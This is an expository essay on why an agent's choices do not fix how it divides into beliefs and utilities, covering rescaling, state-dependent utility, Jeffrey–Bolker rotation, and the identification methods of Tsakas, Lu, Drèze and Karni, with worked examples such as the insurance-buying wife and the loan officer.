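# What, besides its choices, could fix how an agent divides into beliefs and goals

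## Why choices alone do not separate beliefs from utilities

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, describes an agent using probabilities and a utility function. The probabilities represent how likely the agent takes each possible state of the world to be, and the utility function measures how good each outcome is to the agent. A belief–utility split describes an agent using one set of probabilities and one utility function. An agent's choice behavior is what it picks or would pick from the options offered. Many different splits explain the same choice behavior equally well, so an observer who knows only that behavior cannot tell which split is right.

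The essay *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates this with two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn. Both used to fund a malaria charity. They gave research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend, a 0.001% chance of working. They thought success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so the research was worth 100,000 lives in expectation, less than the malaria charity could achieve. Both now fund alignment research instead. April has come to think it has a 10% chance of working. Autumn still says 0.001%, but moral arguments about the long-term future have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Either change raises the research's expected value to 1 billion lives, so the two women make the same donations even though April changed her mind about a fact and Autumn about what matters.

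The same essay has an investor, Bart, who buys bonds and avoids stocks. Perhaps losing money would hurt him badly because it is his retirement fund, or perhaps he grew up during a crash and overrates the chance of another. Either would explain his choices. Professional traders use this fact to simplify their mathematics. They often price financial products as if losses were more likely than they are, which moves their dislike of losses from the utilities into the probabilities.

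### Expected utility, reward and value

The quantity on which April and Autumn agree is an expected utility. In the framework of Leonard Savage, whose axioms of 1954 are the best-known foundation of the subject, there is a list of states of the world, exactly one of which is actual. An act f yields some outcome f(s) in each state s. The agent gives each state a probability p(s) and each outcome x a utility u(x), and the expected utility of the act is

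EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

that is, the utility of what the act yields in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up over all the states. An agent that maximizes expected utility picks an act for which this sum is largest.

The formula derives choices from probabilities and utilities. As Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the usual justifications of the theory work in reverse, starting from an agent's preferences among acts and calculating the probabilities and utilities that those preferences imply. The ambiguity arises in this reverse calculation.

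Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, has its own terms for the parts of an agent. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a robot that collects cans. At each step the robot can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base and recharge. Its reward function, which scores states or steps, counts the cans. Its policy is the complete rule for turning observations into actions, here its battery reading into one of the three moves. A world model, if the robot has one, predicts what will happen, for instance that searching will run the battery down. A value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a state.

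Value functions depend on more than utilities, though the two are easy to confuse. A low battery has a low value for the robot even though the reward function counts only cans, because the robot will collect fewer cans with a low battery. That value depends on facts about batteries and, as Sutton and Barto note, on the robot's policy. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents playing games with a partner, where the value of a move can change with assumptions about how the partner will respond even when the agent's preferences over outcomes do not.

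Human wants have the same layered structure. In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone wants a hammer because they want to hang a picture and believe that a hammer will let them do it. Without that belief, they would not want the hammer. The notes distinguish such derived wants from an agent's intrinsic utilities, which attach only to outcomes described fully enough to settle everything the agent cares about. Any set of probabilities is compatible with any set of intrinsic utilities. A final goal, something the agent wants for its own sake, is part of its intrinsic utilities. It is therefore no puzzle that value functions and derived wants mix fact and preference. The harder problem is that the effects of probabilities and intrinsic utilities on choice can't be told apart, even though the theory keeps the two strictly separate.

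### Rescaling

Suppose an agent has probabilities p and utilities u, and an observer would rather describe it with some other probabilities q. Both p and q must give every state a chance above zero; otherwise q is arbitrary. The observer defines a new utility for each state:

v_s(x) = u(x) · p(s)/q(s).

Multiplying v_s(x) by the new probability q(s) cancels the q(s), so q(s) · v_s(x) = p(s) · u(x). Every term in the sum for expected utility is unchanged, so every act keeps its expected utility and no choice changes, actual or hypothetical. This operation, called rescaling, changes the probabilities and divides the change back out of the utilities. Its one visible drawback is that the same prize now has a different utility in different states, which economists call state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that choices place no constraint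 on the agent's probabilities except that none of them can be zero. A recent statistical treatment, *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), says that beliefs and utilities can become "confounded" in the same way, since a high value may come from thinking a state likely or from caring a great deal about what happens in it.

Ordinary people have state-dependent utility, so it is more than an algebraic trick. The economist Robert Aumann described a case to Savage in a letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, about a man whose wife is gravely ill and whose enjoyment of money depends on whether she lives. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) reverses the roles and adds figures. A man is paralyzed by Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological condition, and may or may not recover within the year. His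 wife values extra money more if he recovers, since they could then spend it together. An observer sees that she is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed.

If he recovers, the policy leaves her $10,000 down. If he does not, it leaves her $90,000 up. Let p be her probability that he recovers, and let each dollar be worth g₁ to her if he recovers and g₂ if he does not. Her indifference means that

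p · g₁ · 10,000 = (1 − p) · g₂ · 90,000.

If a dollar is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, p is 0.90, but if it is worth three times as much when he recovers, p is 0.75. The change in p from 0.90 to 0.75 is offset by multiplying her utilities by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, in the recovery state and by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, in the paralysis state. The first factor is three times the second, which matches the threefold difference in the value of a dollar. Further insurance offers could not distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same choice for every offer at any price.

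### What Savage's axioms rule out

As Tsakas reports, Savage conceded to Aumann that "the problem is serious" but was prepared to put up with it for lack of a better theory. Yet his theorem is famous for yielding a unique set of probabilities, and two of his axioms seem meant to rule out state-dependent utility. P3 requires that an agent who prefers one prize to another still prefer it within any event that matters to its choices. P4 requires that the agent's choice of which of two events to bet on not depend on the size of the prizes.

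These axioms do rule out some cases. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes Aumann's husband a surgeon whose wife would like his expert opinion of the operation, and describes four ways he might react if she died. In one he would become cautious, so that x dollars would have utility x if she lived but √x if she died. Suppose he thinks her death has probability 1/2, and compare a bet on her death with a bet on some event of probability 1/10 in which she lives. With $100 at stake he prefers the second bet (an expected utility of 10 against 5), but with $9 at stake he prefers the first (1.5 against 0.9), which violates P4. In another he would become ascetic and prefer less money to more, which violates P3.

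In the remaining two versions, he obeys every axiom, but his bets still misrepresent his beliefs. If his wife's death would leave him so devastated that no sum of money made any difference, he will never pay anything to bet on it, and an observer who follows Savage's method will conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. If her death would only leave him downhearted, so that each dollar gave him half the pleasure it would if she lived, the observer will infer that he gives her a 2/3 chance of survival when he actually gives her 1/2.

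Tightening the axioms would not help, because they are conditions on preferences, and rescaling leaves every preference unchanged. If one split satisfies them, so do all its rescalings. The axioms guarantee that in one of the many splits that fit, utility does not depend on the state, but they do not guarantee that this split is the agent's own. The split in Savage's theorem is unique only once someone has decided to look for one with state-independent utility.

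Assuming that utility is state-independent does not settle an agent's probabilities, because the result depends on which prizes are assumed to have the same utility in every state. Baccelli gives an example that goes back to Schervish and colleagues (1990), in which prizes can come in two currencies. A foreign coin is worth one home coin if some event E happens and two home coins if it does not. The agent is indifferent between betting on E and against it when the prizes are in home coins. An observer who assumes that a home coin has the same utility in both states concludes that E has probability 1/2. An observer who assumes this of foreign coins notices that the agent pays twice as much for a foreign coin if E fails as for one if E happens, and concludes that E has probability 1/3. Both observers account for the agent's choices with a state-independent utility, and they differ only in which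 currency they use as the unit of account.

Choices do sometimes reveal beliefs if the agent departs from the formula above. Jacques Drèze argued in 1961 that an agent's choices may reveal its probabilities if it can influence which state comes about. Baccelli explains why, and extends the point to agents with no such influence who follow certain rules other than expected utility, such as judging each act by the least favorable of several sets of probabilities. In both cases the probabilities used to evaluate an act vary from act to act, so a rescaling that fits one act will generally not fit another. With enough independent variation, only one division into probabilities and utilities fits all the choices. But the argument assumes that utility does not depend on state and act together, and no choice could confirm that assumption. Choices also still leave the division completely ambiguous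 for an ordinary maximizer of expected utility.

A practical problem remains even if we assume that utilities do not depend on the state. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated agents that choose with some randomness, then tried to recover their beliefs and utilities from their choices. Helzner could estimate quite precisely how closely an agent tracked expected utility, but could learn little about its beliefs or utilities, because higher probabilities could offset lower utilities over a wide range. Helzner then added choices between lotteries with known odds, which in principle fix the utilities. At realistic sample sizes, this reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. This result concerns limited data and is much weaker than the rescaling result, but anyone who works from a real agent's choices faces both problems.

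### Mixing probability with utility

A different theory of choice allows a second kind of freedom. In the version of decision theory due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, with axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, agents rank propositions such as "it will be sunny tomorrow", where Savage's agents rank acts that attach prizes to states. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the various ways it could come true, weighted by how likely each is given the proposition. Write P(A) for the probability of a proposition A, U(A) for its utility, and Q(A) for the product P(A) · U(A). Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out Bolker's theorem: a new pair P′ and Q′ represents the same preferences exactly when

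Q′ = aQ + bP and P′ = cQ + dP,

where ad − bc is positive, P′ is positive for every proposition in the ranking, and P′ still adds up to 1. The new probability can thus contain a share of the old probability-times-utility.

The effect is easier to see if the scale is set so that a proposition certain to be true has utility zero. Then, leaving aside the choice of unit, the change comes to

P′(A) = P(A) · (1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = U(A) / (1 + cU(A)).

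The product of probability and utility is again unchanged, so this is rescaling with one adjustable number, c, instead of freely chosen new probabilities. Suppose an agent gives sun and rain a probability of 1/2 each, with utilities of 1 and −1. Setting c to 0.5 produces an agent who gives sun a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and rain a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. The second agent is more confident of sun and dislikes rain more, but has the same preferences as the first. The order cannot change because U/(1 + cU) increases with U as long as 1 + cU stays positive.

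Vladimir Nesov noticed in 2009 that probability and utility could exchange roles in this way. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later represented the idea geometrically, with P and Q as the two coordinates of an arrow and a proposition's utility as the arrow's slope. The transformation is called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation because it rotates all the arrows together, which preserves their order.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* contains a formula that seems to get around the whole difficulty, since it computes an agent's probability for A from nothing but utilities:

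P(A) = (U(A or not-A) − U(not-A)) / (U(A) − U(not-A)).

The formula gives 1/2 for the first set of numbers for sun and rain and 3/4 for the second. It is correct, but using it requires the utilities, and the preferences determine those only up to a rotation.

This freedom disappears in one case, when the agent's utilities have no upper or lower bound. Any nonzero c would then make 1 + cU negative for some proposition, and a probability cannot be negative, so c must be zero and the probabilities are unique. Broome adds that nobody has given an intuitive account of what preferences must be like for their utilities to be unbounded in both directions. Theories in Savage's style rule out the rotation because they require the agent to rank every assignment of prizes to states, including causally impossible ones such as a coin toss that settles tomorrow's weather. But as the insurance case shows,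 these extra preferences do not rule out the general form of rescaling.

### What "the correct split" could mean

Given so many equivalent descriptions, why describe agents with beliefs and values at all? Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, raised this question in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). He asked why human preferences should have the structure of expected utility even approximately, and why, if they do, people represent them with this pair of functions rather than one of the others. The division matters, he explained, because people treat beliefs as things that can be right or wrong and extend much less of that attitude to values. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of Coherent Extrapolated Volition has an AI work out what an idealized humanity would want, correcting its mistaken beliefs but respecting its values. What such an AI may correct therefore depends on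 what counts as a belief and what counts as a value.

The replies were tentative. Dai himself suggested that a probability function plus a utility function takes less computation than two probability functions, since only the probability function needs revising when evidence comes in. He also thought that evolution might have favored people who share their starting probabilities and differ only in their utilities, because they can simply tell each other their conclusions. Another participant held that the choice of representation is "all interpretation" because no behavior depends on it. Dai answered that what Yudkowsky's AI would do depends on it.

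The two sides may not have meant the same thing by a correct split between beliefs and utilities. On a causal reading, a split is correct if it matches the internal states that produce the agent's choices. Tsakas's argument is consistent with this reading. He assumes that the wife has an actual belief about her husband's recovery, which nobody can observe directly, and he calls it arbitrary to settle on 0.90 when infinitely many other probabilities fit her choices equally well.

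An interpretive reading does not need that assumption. On this reading, the correct split is whichever makes the best overall sense of the agent, given what it has seen, what it says and how it behaves across its life. If April has just read a stack of promising research results and Autumn a stack of moral philosophy, that is a good reason to describe them differently, whatever their brains contain. Their bets alone would never provide that reason, so the interpreter has to use more than choices.

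On a predictive reading, the only question is which split forecasts best. Tsakas observes that all the splits predict the wife's insurance purchases equally well. They give different forecasts when someone uses her probability without the utilities it was paired with, such as to guess whether she will book a holiday for next summer. The guess combines her probability with a fresh estimate of how much she would enjoy the trip, but the 0.90 was correct only alongside its own utilities. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) applies a related test to language models. If a model acts on the belief it states, then, once that belief is known, the rest of the context should add nothing to a forecast of its action.

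These readings can disagree about the same agent. Commenters on Dai's question argued over a dog that stops barking after being hurt for it. One said that the dog had gained the belief that barking brings pain and that its values hadn't changed. Another thought it more likely that the connections leading to a "barking" neuron had simply weakened, which is not clearly a change in either beliefs or values. If the second commenter is right, the dog has no correct split between beliefs and values in the causal sense, though describing it as having beliefs may still predict its behavior well.

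Three kinds of fact besides an agent's choices might settle how it divides into beliefs and utilities. The first is inner architecture, since an agent may have separate parts for predicting and evaluating, though the dog may not. The second is simplicity, since one of the many equivalent splits may have a shorter description than the rest. But as with the two currencies, what looks simple can depend on the units. The third is response to evidence, since beliefs should presumably change when evidence arrives and utilities should not.

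A crude version of the evidence test fails, although evidence looks like the easiest of these tests to apply. A comment on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* imagines a founder with a 10% chance of making $9 billion who finds it more comforting to think of a 90% chance of making $1 billion. Both have an expected value of $0.9 billion. The founder then gets news that is twice as likely if the company will succeed as if it will fail. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, raises 10% to about 18% and 90% to about 95%. The company's expected value is now $1.64 billion on the honest figures and $0.95 billion on the comforting ones. For the two to match, the founder's probability of making $1 billion would have to be 164%.

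The trouble arises only because the founder adjusted the value of this one prize and nothing else. If the founder rescales the value of all money, in success and in failure, the two descriptions give the same ranking of options before and after the news, because the news multiplies the probability of each state by the same factor in both descriptions. The descriptions still differ in how likely the news was. If it had an 80% chance of arriving given success and a 40% chance given failure, a founder who starts with a 10% probability of success expects the news with probability 44%, and one who starts at 90% expects it with probability 76%. Evidence can therefore distinguish the two descriptions only if something other than the founder's bets on the company shows how probable the news seemed to the founder.

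## Identifying a wife's beliefs from how she responds to news of a drug trial

Suppose the wife in the insurance example sees a scan of her husband's nerves. A good scan should raise her probability that he will recover, but should not change how much she values money if he does or if he doesn't. We still can't separate her beliefs from her utilities by comparing the insurance she would buy before and after the scan, for the same reason that we couldn't use news about the company to decide between the two descriptions of the founder.

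Let L(x|s) be the probability of scan result x in state s. Bayes's rule turns her prior probability p(s), the one she holds before the scan, into the posterior p(s|x) = p(s) · L(x|s)/P(x), where P(x) is the overall probability of result x. An observer who favors a rescaled description starts from q(s) instead, updates it using the same L(x|s), and keeps the rescaled utilities v_s. The ratio p(s)/q(s) in v_s cancels just as it did before the scan, which leaves

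Σ q(s|x) · v_s(f(s)) = [P(x)/Q(x)] · Σ p(s|x) · u(f(s)).

The factor P(x)/Q(x) is the same for every act, so both descriptions still rank the acts identically. More news just introduces another common factor. The two descriptions therefore predict the same choices after any amount of evidence, provided they agree on how likely each result is in each state.

### How often each signal comes

As with the founder, the descriptions still disagree about whether the probability of the news was P(x) or Q(x). This can matter when an observer sees many similar cases. For example, a loan officer might think each applicant is equally likely to repay or default, a prior of (0.50, 0.50), and read credit reports that are right 80% of the time. A favorable report moves her to (0.80, 0.20) and an unfavorable one to (0.20, 0.80). Each kind comes half the time, so her posteriors average to her prior.

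We can instead describe her with the prior (1/3, 2/3) if we multiply her utilities by 1.5 when the applicant repays and by 0.75 when the applicant defaults. Her posteriors then become (0.67, 0.33) after a favorable report and (0.11, 0.89) after an unfavorable one. Each report comes half the time, so the posteriors average (0.39, 0.61), which differs from the prior. An agent's posteriors must average to its prior when weighted by how likely the agent thought each signal was, so the rescaled description fails if one half is the right weight. Someone whose prior was (1/3, 2/3) would expect favorable reports only 40% of the time, and with weights of 40% and 60% the posteriors do average to (0.33, 0.67).

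*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) proves two results for data of this kind, which record how often an agent picks each option over many cases. If the agent is observed under two conditions, and its signals are strictly more informative in one than in the other, the choice frequencies determine both its beliefs and its state-dependent utilities. If the observer already knows the signal structure, the L(x|s) above, one condition is enough.

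The loan officer illustrates both results. If the observer knows that the reports are 80% accurate, an officer with prior r for repayment should expect favorable reports with probability 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r). This equals the observed one half only when r is 1/2. If the observer does not know the accuracy, one treatment is not enough to identify r. The rescaled posteriors would also fit an officer with a prior of 0.39 whose reports correctly identify 86% of those who repay and 73% of those who default.

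A second treatment with 90% accurate reports rules that description out. The officer's actual posteriors for repayment are now 0.90 and 0.10, which still average 0.50. The rescaled posteriors are 0.82 and 0.05, which average 0.44. The rescaled description therefore requires a prior of 0.39 in the first treatment and 0.44 in the second, although nothing about the officer differs before she opens a report. The priors differ because rescaling turns a true posterior of t into t/(2 − t). This function curves upward, so its average rises as more accurate reports push the true posteriors further apart.

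This argument replaces the assumption of state-independent utility with one of calibrated expectations, meaning that the agent expects each signal as often as it actually comes. The conclusion depends entirely on this assumption. Suppose a second officer really has the prior (1/3, 2/3) and the rescaled utilities. By the identity above, she makes the same decision as the first officer on every file and in both treatments. An observer who assumes calibration will conclude that she too has a prior of 1/2, and will mistake her excessive pessimism for a stronger dislike of defaults than she actually has. Lu proposes using the method to identify biases in loan approvals, hiring and medical advice, where it often matters whether a bias comes from a mistaken belief or from a preference.

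The method also needs many independent cases. Tsakas points out that it therefore can't be used for one-off events such as the husband's illness, where the only outcome to observe is whether he recovers within the year.

### Betting on the drug

Tsakas's own method is designed for such events. The husband is eligible for a trial of an experimental drug. His wife knows that half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, but not which he got. His treatment serves as a proxy, a second uncertain matter that is connected to the one of interest but that she has less reason to care about.

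The observer asks the wife for the probability that her husband got the drug if he recovers, and the probability that he got it if he stays paralyzed. Once his condition is known, the observer pays her for the answer that applies and ignores the other. The payment could follow a quadratic scoring rule, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty proportional to the square of her error.

Asking her directly for the probability p of his recovery would not work, even with this rule. Suppose, as before, that a dollar is worth g₁ to her if he recovers and g₂ if he does not. The report r that serves her best then satisfies

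r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] · (g₁/g₂),

so she reports her true probability only if g₁ and g₂ are equal. The question about the drug if he recovers avoids this problem. Whichever treatment he got, she receives the money in a world where he has recovered, so both possible payments are multiplied by g₁ and it cancels. In the question about the drug if he stays paralyzed, g₂ cancels in the same way. Her stake in his health is as large as ever, but neither question asks her to compare money across the two states of health.

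In Tsakas's example, she answers 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he stays paralyzed. Let λ be her overall probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. Her two answers must average to the known 50% chance of getting the drug:

0.80λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50,

so λ is 0.25. Multiplying through gives her probability for each combination.

| | Recovers | Stays paralyzed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
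| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Because the placebo is inert, the probability she assigns to his recovery without any trial equals the probability she assigns to it given the placebo, which is 0.05 out of 0.50, or 0.10. Her indifference to the insurance policy then implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. Assuming state-independent utility, or asking her directly with the scoring rule, would have put her probability of his recovery at 0.90. The numbers are invented, but they show how large the error can be.

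Tsakas's Theorem 1 extends the calculation to any finite number of states. It relies on three assumptions:

- Once she knows her husband's state of health, the wife has no stake in which treatment he got. This replaces state-independent utility.
- Some event involving the proxy, here his getting the placebo, leaves her belief about his recovery where it would have been without the trial. He must therefore not know that he is in a trial, in case a placebo effect helps him.
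- Her probability that he got the drug matches the announced 50%.

Given these assumptions, the theorem identifies her belief uniquely if and only if her probabilities for the proxy in the different states are linearly independent. With two states, this means her two answers must differ. If she had answered 0.50 both times, any λ would have satisfied the equation. With more states, each state has its own unknown weight, so the proxy must have at least as many possible values as there are states.

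This result is sensitive to the assumptions. Suppose the drug had side effects that made each dollar twice as useful to her, whether or not he recovered. Her answers of 0.80 and 0.40 would then reflect true conditional probabilities of 0.67 and 0.25, and the same calculation would put her probability of his recovery without the trial at 0.40 instead of 0.10. If she instead distrusted the announcement and thought he had a 60% chance of getting the drug, the correct figure would be 0.25.

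The observer can't check the 50% by having her bet only on whether her husband got the drug. He is more likely to have recovered if he got it, and money is worth far more to her if he recovered. With the figures in the table, she would bet as though the chance that he got the drug were 79%, even though she believes it is 50%. Tsakas accepts that choices cannot confirm any of the three assumptions. Some patterns of choice would show that a proxy is unsuitable, but none could show that it is suitable.

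The observer has some freedom to choose a proxy for which the assumptions are plausible. One alternative is a gene that half of all men carry and that is associated with recovery but has no other effect. Her belief is then the overall figure λ, because learning that such a gene exists gives her no information about whether her husband has it. With the same two answers, her probability would be 0.25.

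Tsakas also describes a proxy that an observer could construct for almost any question. The observer collects predictions from doctors, medical students or AI tools, and puts a green ball in an urn for each prediction that the husband will recover and a red ball for each that he won't. The observer then adds some meaningless balls, half green and half red, draws one ball, and tells the wife its color and what share of the balls of that color represent real predictions. The proxy is whether the drawn ball was a real prediction or a meaningless one. The wife only has to think that the predictions carry some information, and she seems to have no reason to care which kind of ball it was once she knows how her husband fared.

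The method assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Tsakas (2022) suggests in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that an observer could correct for other ways of updating, using further data on how she revises her beliefs.

### Letting her influence the outcome

A numerical example helps show why Drèze thought that influence over events could reveal beliefs. Suppose the wife thinks her husband has a 1/2 chance of recovery, and that helping him with daily exercises would raise it to 0.8. A rescaled description of her puts the initial chance of recovery at 1/3 and multiplies her utilities by 1.5 if he recovers and by 0.75 if he does not. Matching her evaluation of the options that include the exercises would then require probabilities of 0.8/1.5 for recovery and 0.2/0.75 for non-recovery, or about 0.53 and 0.27, which add up to only 0.80. Scaling them up to sum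 to 1 would overvalue every option that includes the exercises by 25% relative to the options that don't.

A common factor of this kind also appeared when she updated on the scan. It caused no problem there because she never chooses between a good scan and a bad one, whereas she does choose whether to help with the exercises.

In Drèze's version, the observer sees only her bets, not her efforts. If a bet pays out when her husband recovers, she has a reason to work harder for his recovery, so she evaluates each bet using the most favorable probabilities she can bring about. Baccelli (2019) points out in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* that Drèze assumes her efforts have no cost or benefit of their own. Her utilities also must not depend jointly on the state and the act, or they could account for the difference between 0.80 and 1.

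In *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Karni (2008) allows effort to be a burden to the agent but requires the observer to see it. Karni also brings in evidence by having the agent choose among plans, each of which specifies an action and a bet for every possible piece of news and for no news. For example, someone awaiting a cholesterol test might plan a diet and an insurance policy for each result.

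Karni uses these plans to look for constant-utility bets, whose payoffs leave the agent equally well off whatever the outcome. For the wife, this would be a policy that paid just enough if her husband stayed paralyzed to leave her as well off as if he had recovered. The exercises matter to her because of the effort they take and their effect on his chances, and only their effect on his chances depends on what a scan shows. If she holds a constant-utility policy, his chances don't affect her welfare, so the scan should not change how strongly she prefers one course of action to another. The observer can therefore recognize a constant-utility bet by checking that the news doesn't affect her choice of action.

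Another of Karni's axioms, belief consistency, makes the wife's prior the average of her posteriors, weighted by how likely she thinks each piece of news is. It requires her to be indifferent between two bets when there is no news if and only if she is indifferent between them when she must commit to the same bet whatever the news turns out to be. Unlike the argument about the loan officer, the axiom doesn't require her expectations to match the actual frequencies.

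With these and other axioms and enough constant-utility bets, Karni derives a unique set of probabilities for each action. In place of state-independent utility, he assumes that news "affects the decision maker's beliefs but not his tastes" and that how unpleasant an action is doesn't depend on the outcome. The second assumption could easily fail, since months of exercises might seem much harder in retrospect if the husband stayed paralyzed. The method also can't be used if no amount of money could make up for his paralysis, because then there would be no constant-utility bets.

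An agent's beliefs can sometimes be identified from its choices even when it has no influence over events, although economists who followed Drèze came to regard such influence as necessary as well as sufficient. Baccelli shows this for agents who judge each act by its least favorable probabilities, and Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* reaches a similar conclusion for a wide range of theories other than expected utility. But Baccelli adds that the probabilities recovered from such agents seem to mix their beliefs with how much they dislike uncertainty.

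Baccelli also denies that influence is sufficient, and gives a counterexample with three states. Applied to the husband's illness, suppose he might recover fully, partly or not at all, and the wife can choose among therapies of varying risk. A riskier therapy raises the chances of full recovery and of no recovery equally, so the three probabilities are always p, 1 − 2p and p. She could also be described with probabilities of p/2, 1 − 2p and 3p/2, and with her utilities multiplied by 2, 1 and 2/3. The new probabilities add up to 1 for every therapy, and the multipliers cancel the changes in probability, so both descriptions predict the same choices. Drèze and his coauthor Aldo Rustichini had written that beliefs are identified if the agent can influence the probability of every state. The wife can influence all three probabilities here, but she can't vary them independently enough to identify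 her beliefs.

Baccelli's other objection applies even when the probabilities are unique. For example, a manager who can decide whether an employee gets promoted may be willing to bet on the promotion. Her bets reveal the range of probabilities she could bring about, which here is anything from 0 to 1. An observer cannot tell from that range what she thinks of the employee's chances apart from her own power over them. Baccelli concludes that the approach replaces one identification problem with another. The approach also cannot identify beliefs about events the agent cannot affect, such as the weather, or about facts that are already settled. Tsakas's method can identify both kinds of belief.

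### Do these methods find the split or stipulate it?

All four methods work from the agent's choices, and none requires looking inside the agent. They add choices about many loan files, bets on a drug, or plans that depend on news. The extra choices alone do not determine the agent's beliefs and goals, because rescaling the probabilities and utilities over the larger set of possibilities leaves those choices unchanged too. To rule out such rescaling, each method also restricts the agent's expectations or what its utilities may depend on. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences that "extend beyond choices".

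In 2001, the decision theorist Robert Nau went further and held, as Baccelli reports, that a true probability makes sense only as a primitive, something a theory starts from instead of deriving from behavior, and that it can be learned only through "unsubstantiated verbal reports". Baccelli thinks this is too pessimistic, given what choices can reveal about agents who don't maximize expected utility. But Nau's point about primitives has some force even against Tsakas, who assumes that the wife has an actual belief.

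Tsakas describes an older view that there is nothing to measure. It treats state-independent utility as a convenient normalization, so the probabilities that come with it need not match anything in the agent's mind. He replies that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting their bets, as with the wife's holiday. An investor who asks a real estate expert about future house prices wants to use the forecast, and may not care whether the expert will buy a house.

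If there is an actual belief, these methods can find it, provided their assumptions are true. Savage's method can too, for an agent whose utilities really are state-independent, but its assumptions are harder to believe here. It assumes that a loving wife values money equally whether or not her husband can move, which is not credible. The newer methods assume that, once she knows how he is, she does not care which color of pill he took, and that is quite credible. Tsakas compares his proxies to instrumental variables in economics, which also replace an implausible assumption about one variable with a more plausible assumption about another.

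If the wife has no actual belief, the proxy method is a convention for assigning her one. Tsakas notes that his mathematics would be the same if "belief" simply meant the probability that the method yields. Anyone who defines belief this way has to say what happens when two proxies yield different probabilities. Suppose the drug trial puts the wife's probability at 0.10 and the urn puts it at 0.40. If she has an actual belief, at least one of the assumptions behind these figures is false, and the observer can investigate which. If her belief is a matter of convention, she has one belief relative to the trial and another relative to the urn, and neither is a mistake.

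## A robot that is unsure of its own objective, and evidence as the mark of belief

Karni's method for identifying the wife's beliefs assumes that news changes what she believes but not what she wants. Many philosophers think this difference is part of what distinguishes beliefs from desires. If they are right, someone who could observe an agent's mental states directly, by talking to the agent or looking inside it, could sort them into beliefs and desires by seeing how each responds to evidence.

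### Direction of fit

Beliefs should change to fit the world, while people try to change the world to fit their desires. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and Elizabeth Anscombe gave the best-known illustration of it in 1957. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has bought the wrong things, but if they don't match the detective's notes, the notes are wrong. Desires are like the list, and beliefs are like the notes.

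Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a test in *The Moral Problem* (1994). Suppose someone believes there is coffee in the pot, or wants there to be, and then sees that the pot is empty. According to Smith, the belief will tend to disappear, while the desire will tend to stay and dispose the person to make some coffee.

*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) gives examples of beliefs that fail Smith's test. Fred is sure that it won't rain, and he stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and nothing he could see would shake him. By Smith's test neither man has a belief, yet Fred isn't just wishing for dry weather, and it is hard to know what Jim's attitude to arithmetic could be if it isn't a belief.

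Sobel and Copp's main objection is that the test presupposes belief. Smith speaks of a perception "with the content that" the pot is empty, rather than of perceiving that it is empty, because anyone who perceives that it is empty already believes it, and a definition of belief can't rely on belief. But a perception with that content may have no effect on belief. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles on a hot, dry road but have no tendency to conclude that the road is wet. A perception changes people's beliefs only if they take it as evidence, and to take something as evidence is already to believe something about it. Sobel and Copp find the same circularity in versions of the test that describe how beliefs ought to respond to perception. They also think that a state is subject to norms of evidence because it is a belief, so those norms can't be what makes it one.

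The circularity is a serious problem for a definition of belief, but it matters less to someone who only wants to sort a particular agent's states into beliefs and desires. An observer who already knows that a driver believes in mirages can work out how seeing a puddle should change the driver's other beliefs. Sobel and Copp themselves allow that beliefs and desires might differ in a broad range of roles taken together, including their roles in inference.

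Desires can also disappear when Smith's test requires them to stay. Sue supports the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, but switches teams whenever they start losing. Seeing them lose ends her desire for them to win, just as it would end a belief that they will win. Smith also suggests that people who desire something will buy tickets in a lottery with that thing as the prize. Sobel and Copp reply that Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest, which no lottery could award.

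Sue is an extreme case of a common tendency to stop wanting what one can't have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes walks away saying that they are probably sour. The fox may have formed a false belief about these grapes, or it may have stopped wanting any grapes, even sweet ones. Either way, it stops wanting these grapes once it sees that it can't reach them, so Smith's test gives the same result. We could tell the two cases apart by giving the fox a sweet grape that had fallen from the bunch. If the fox had only formed a false belief, it should start wanting the rest again, even though it still can't reach them.

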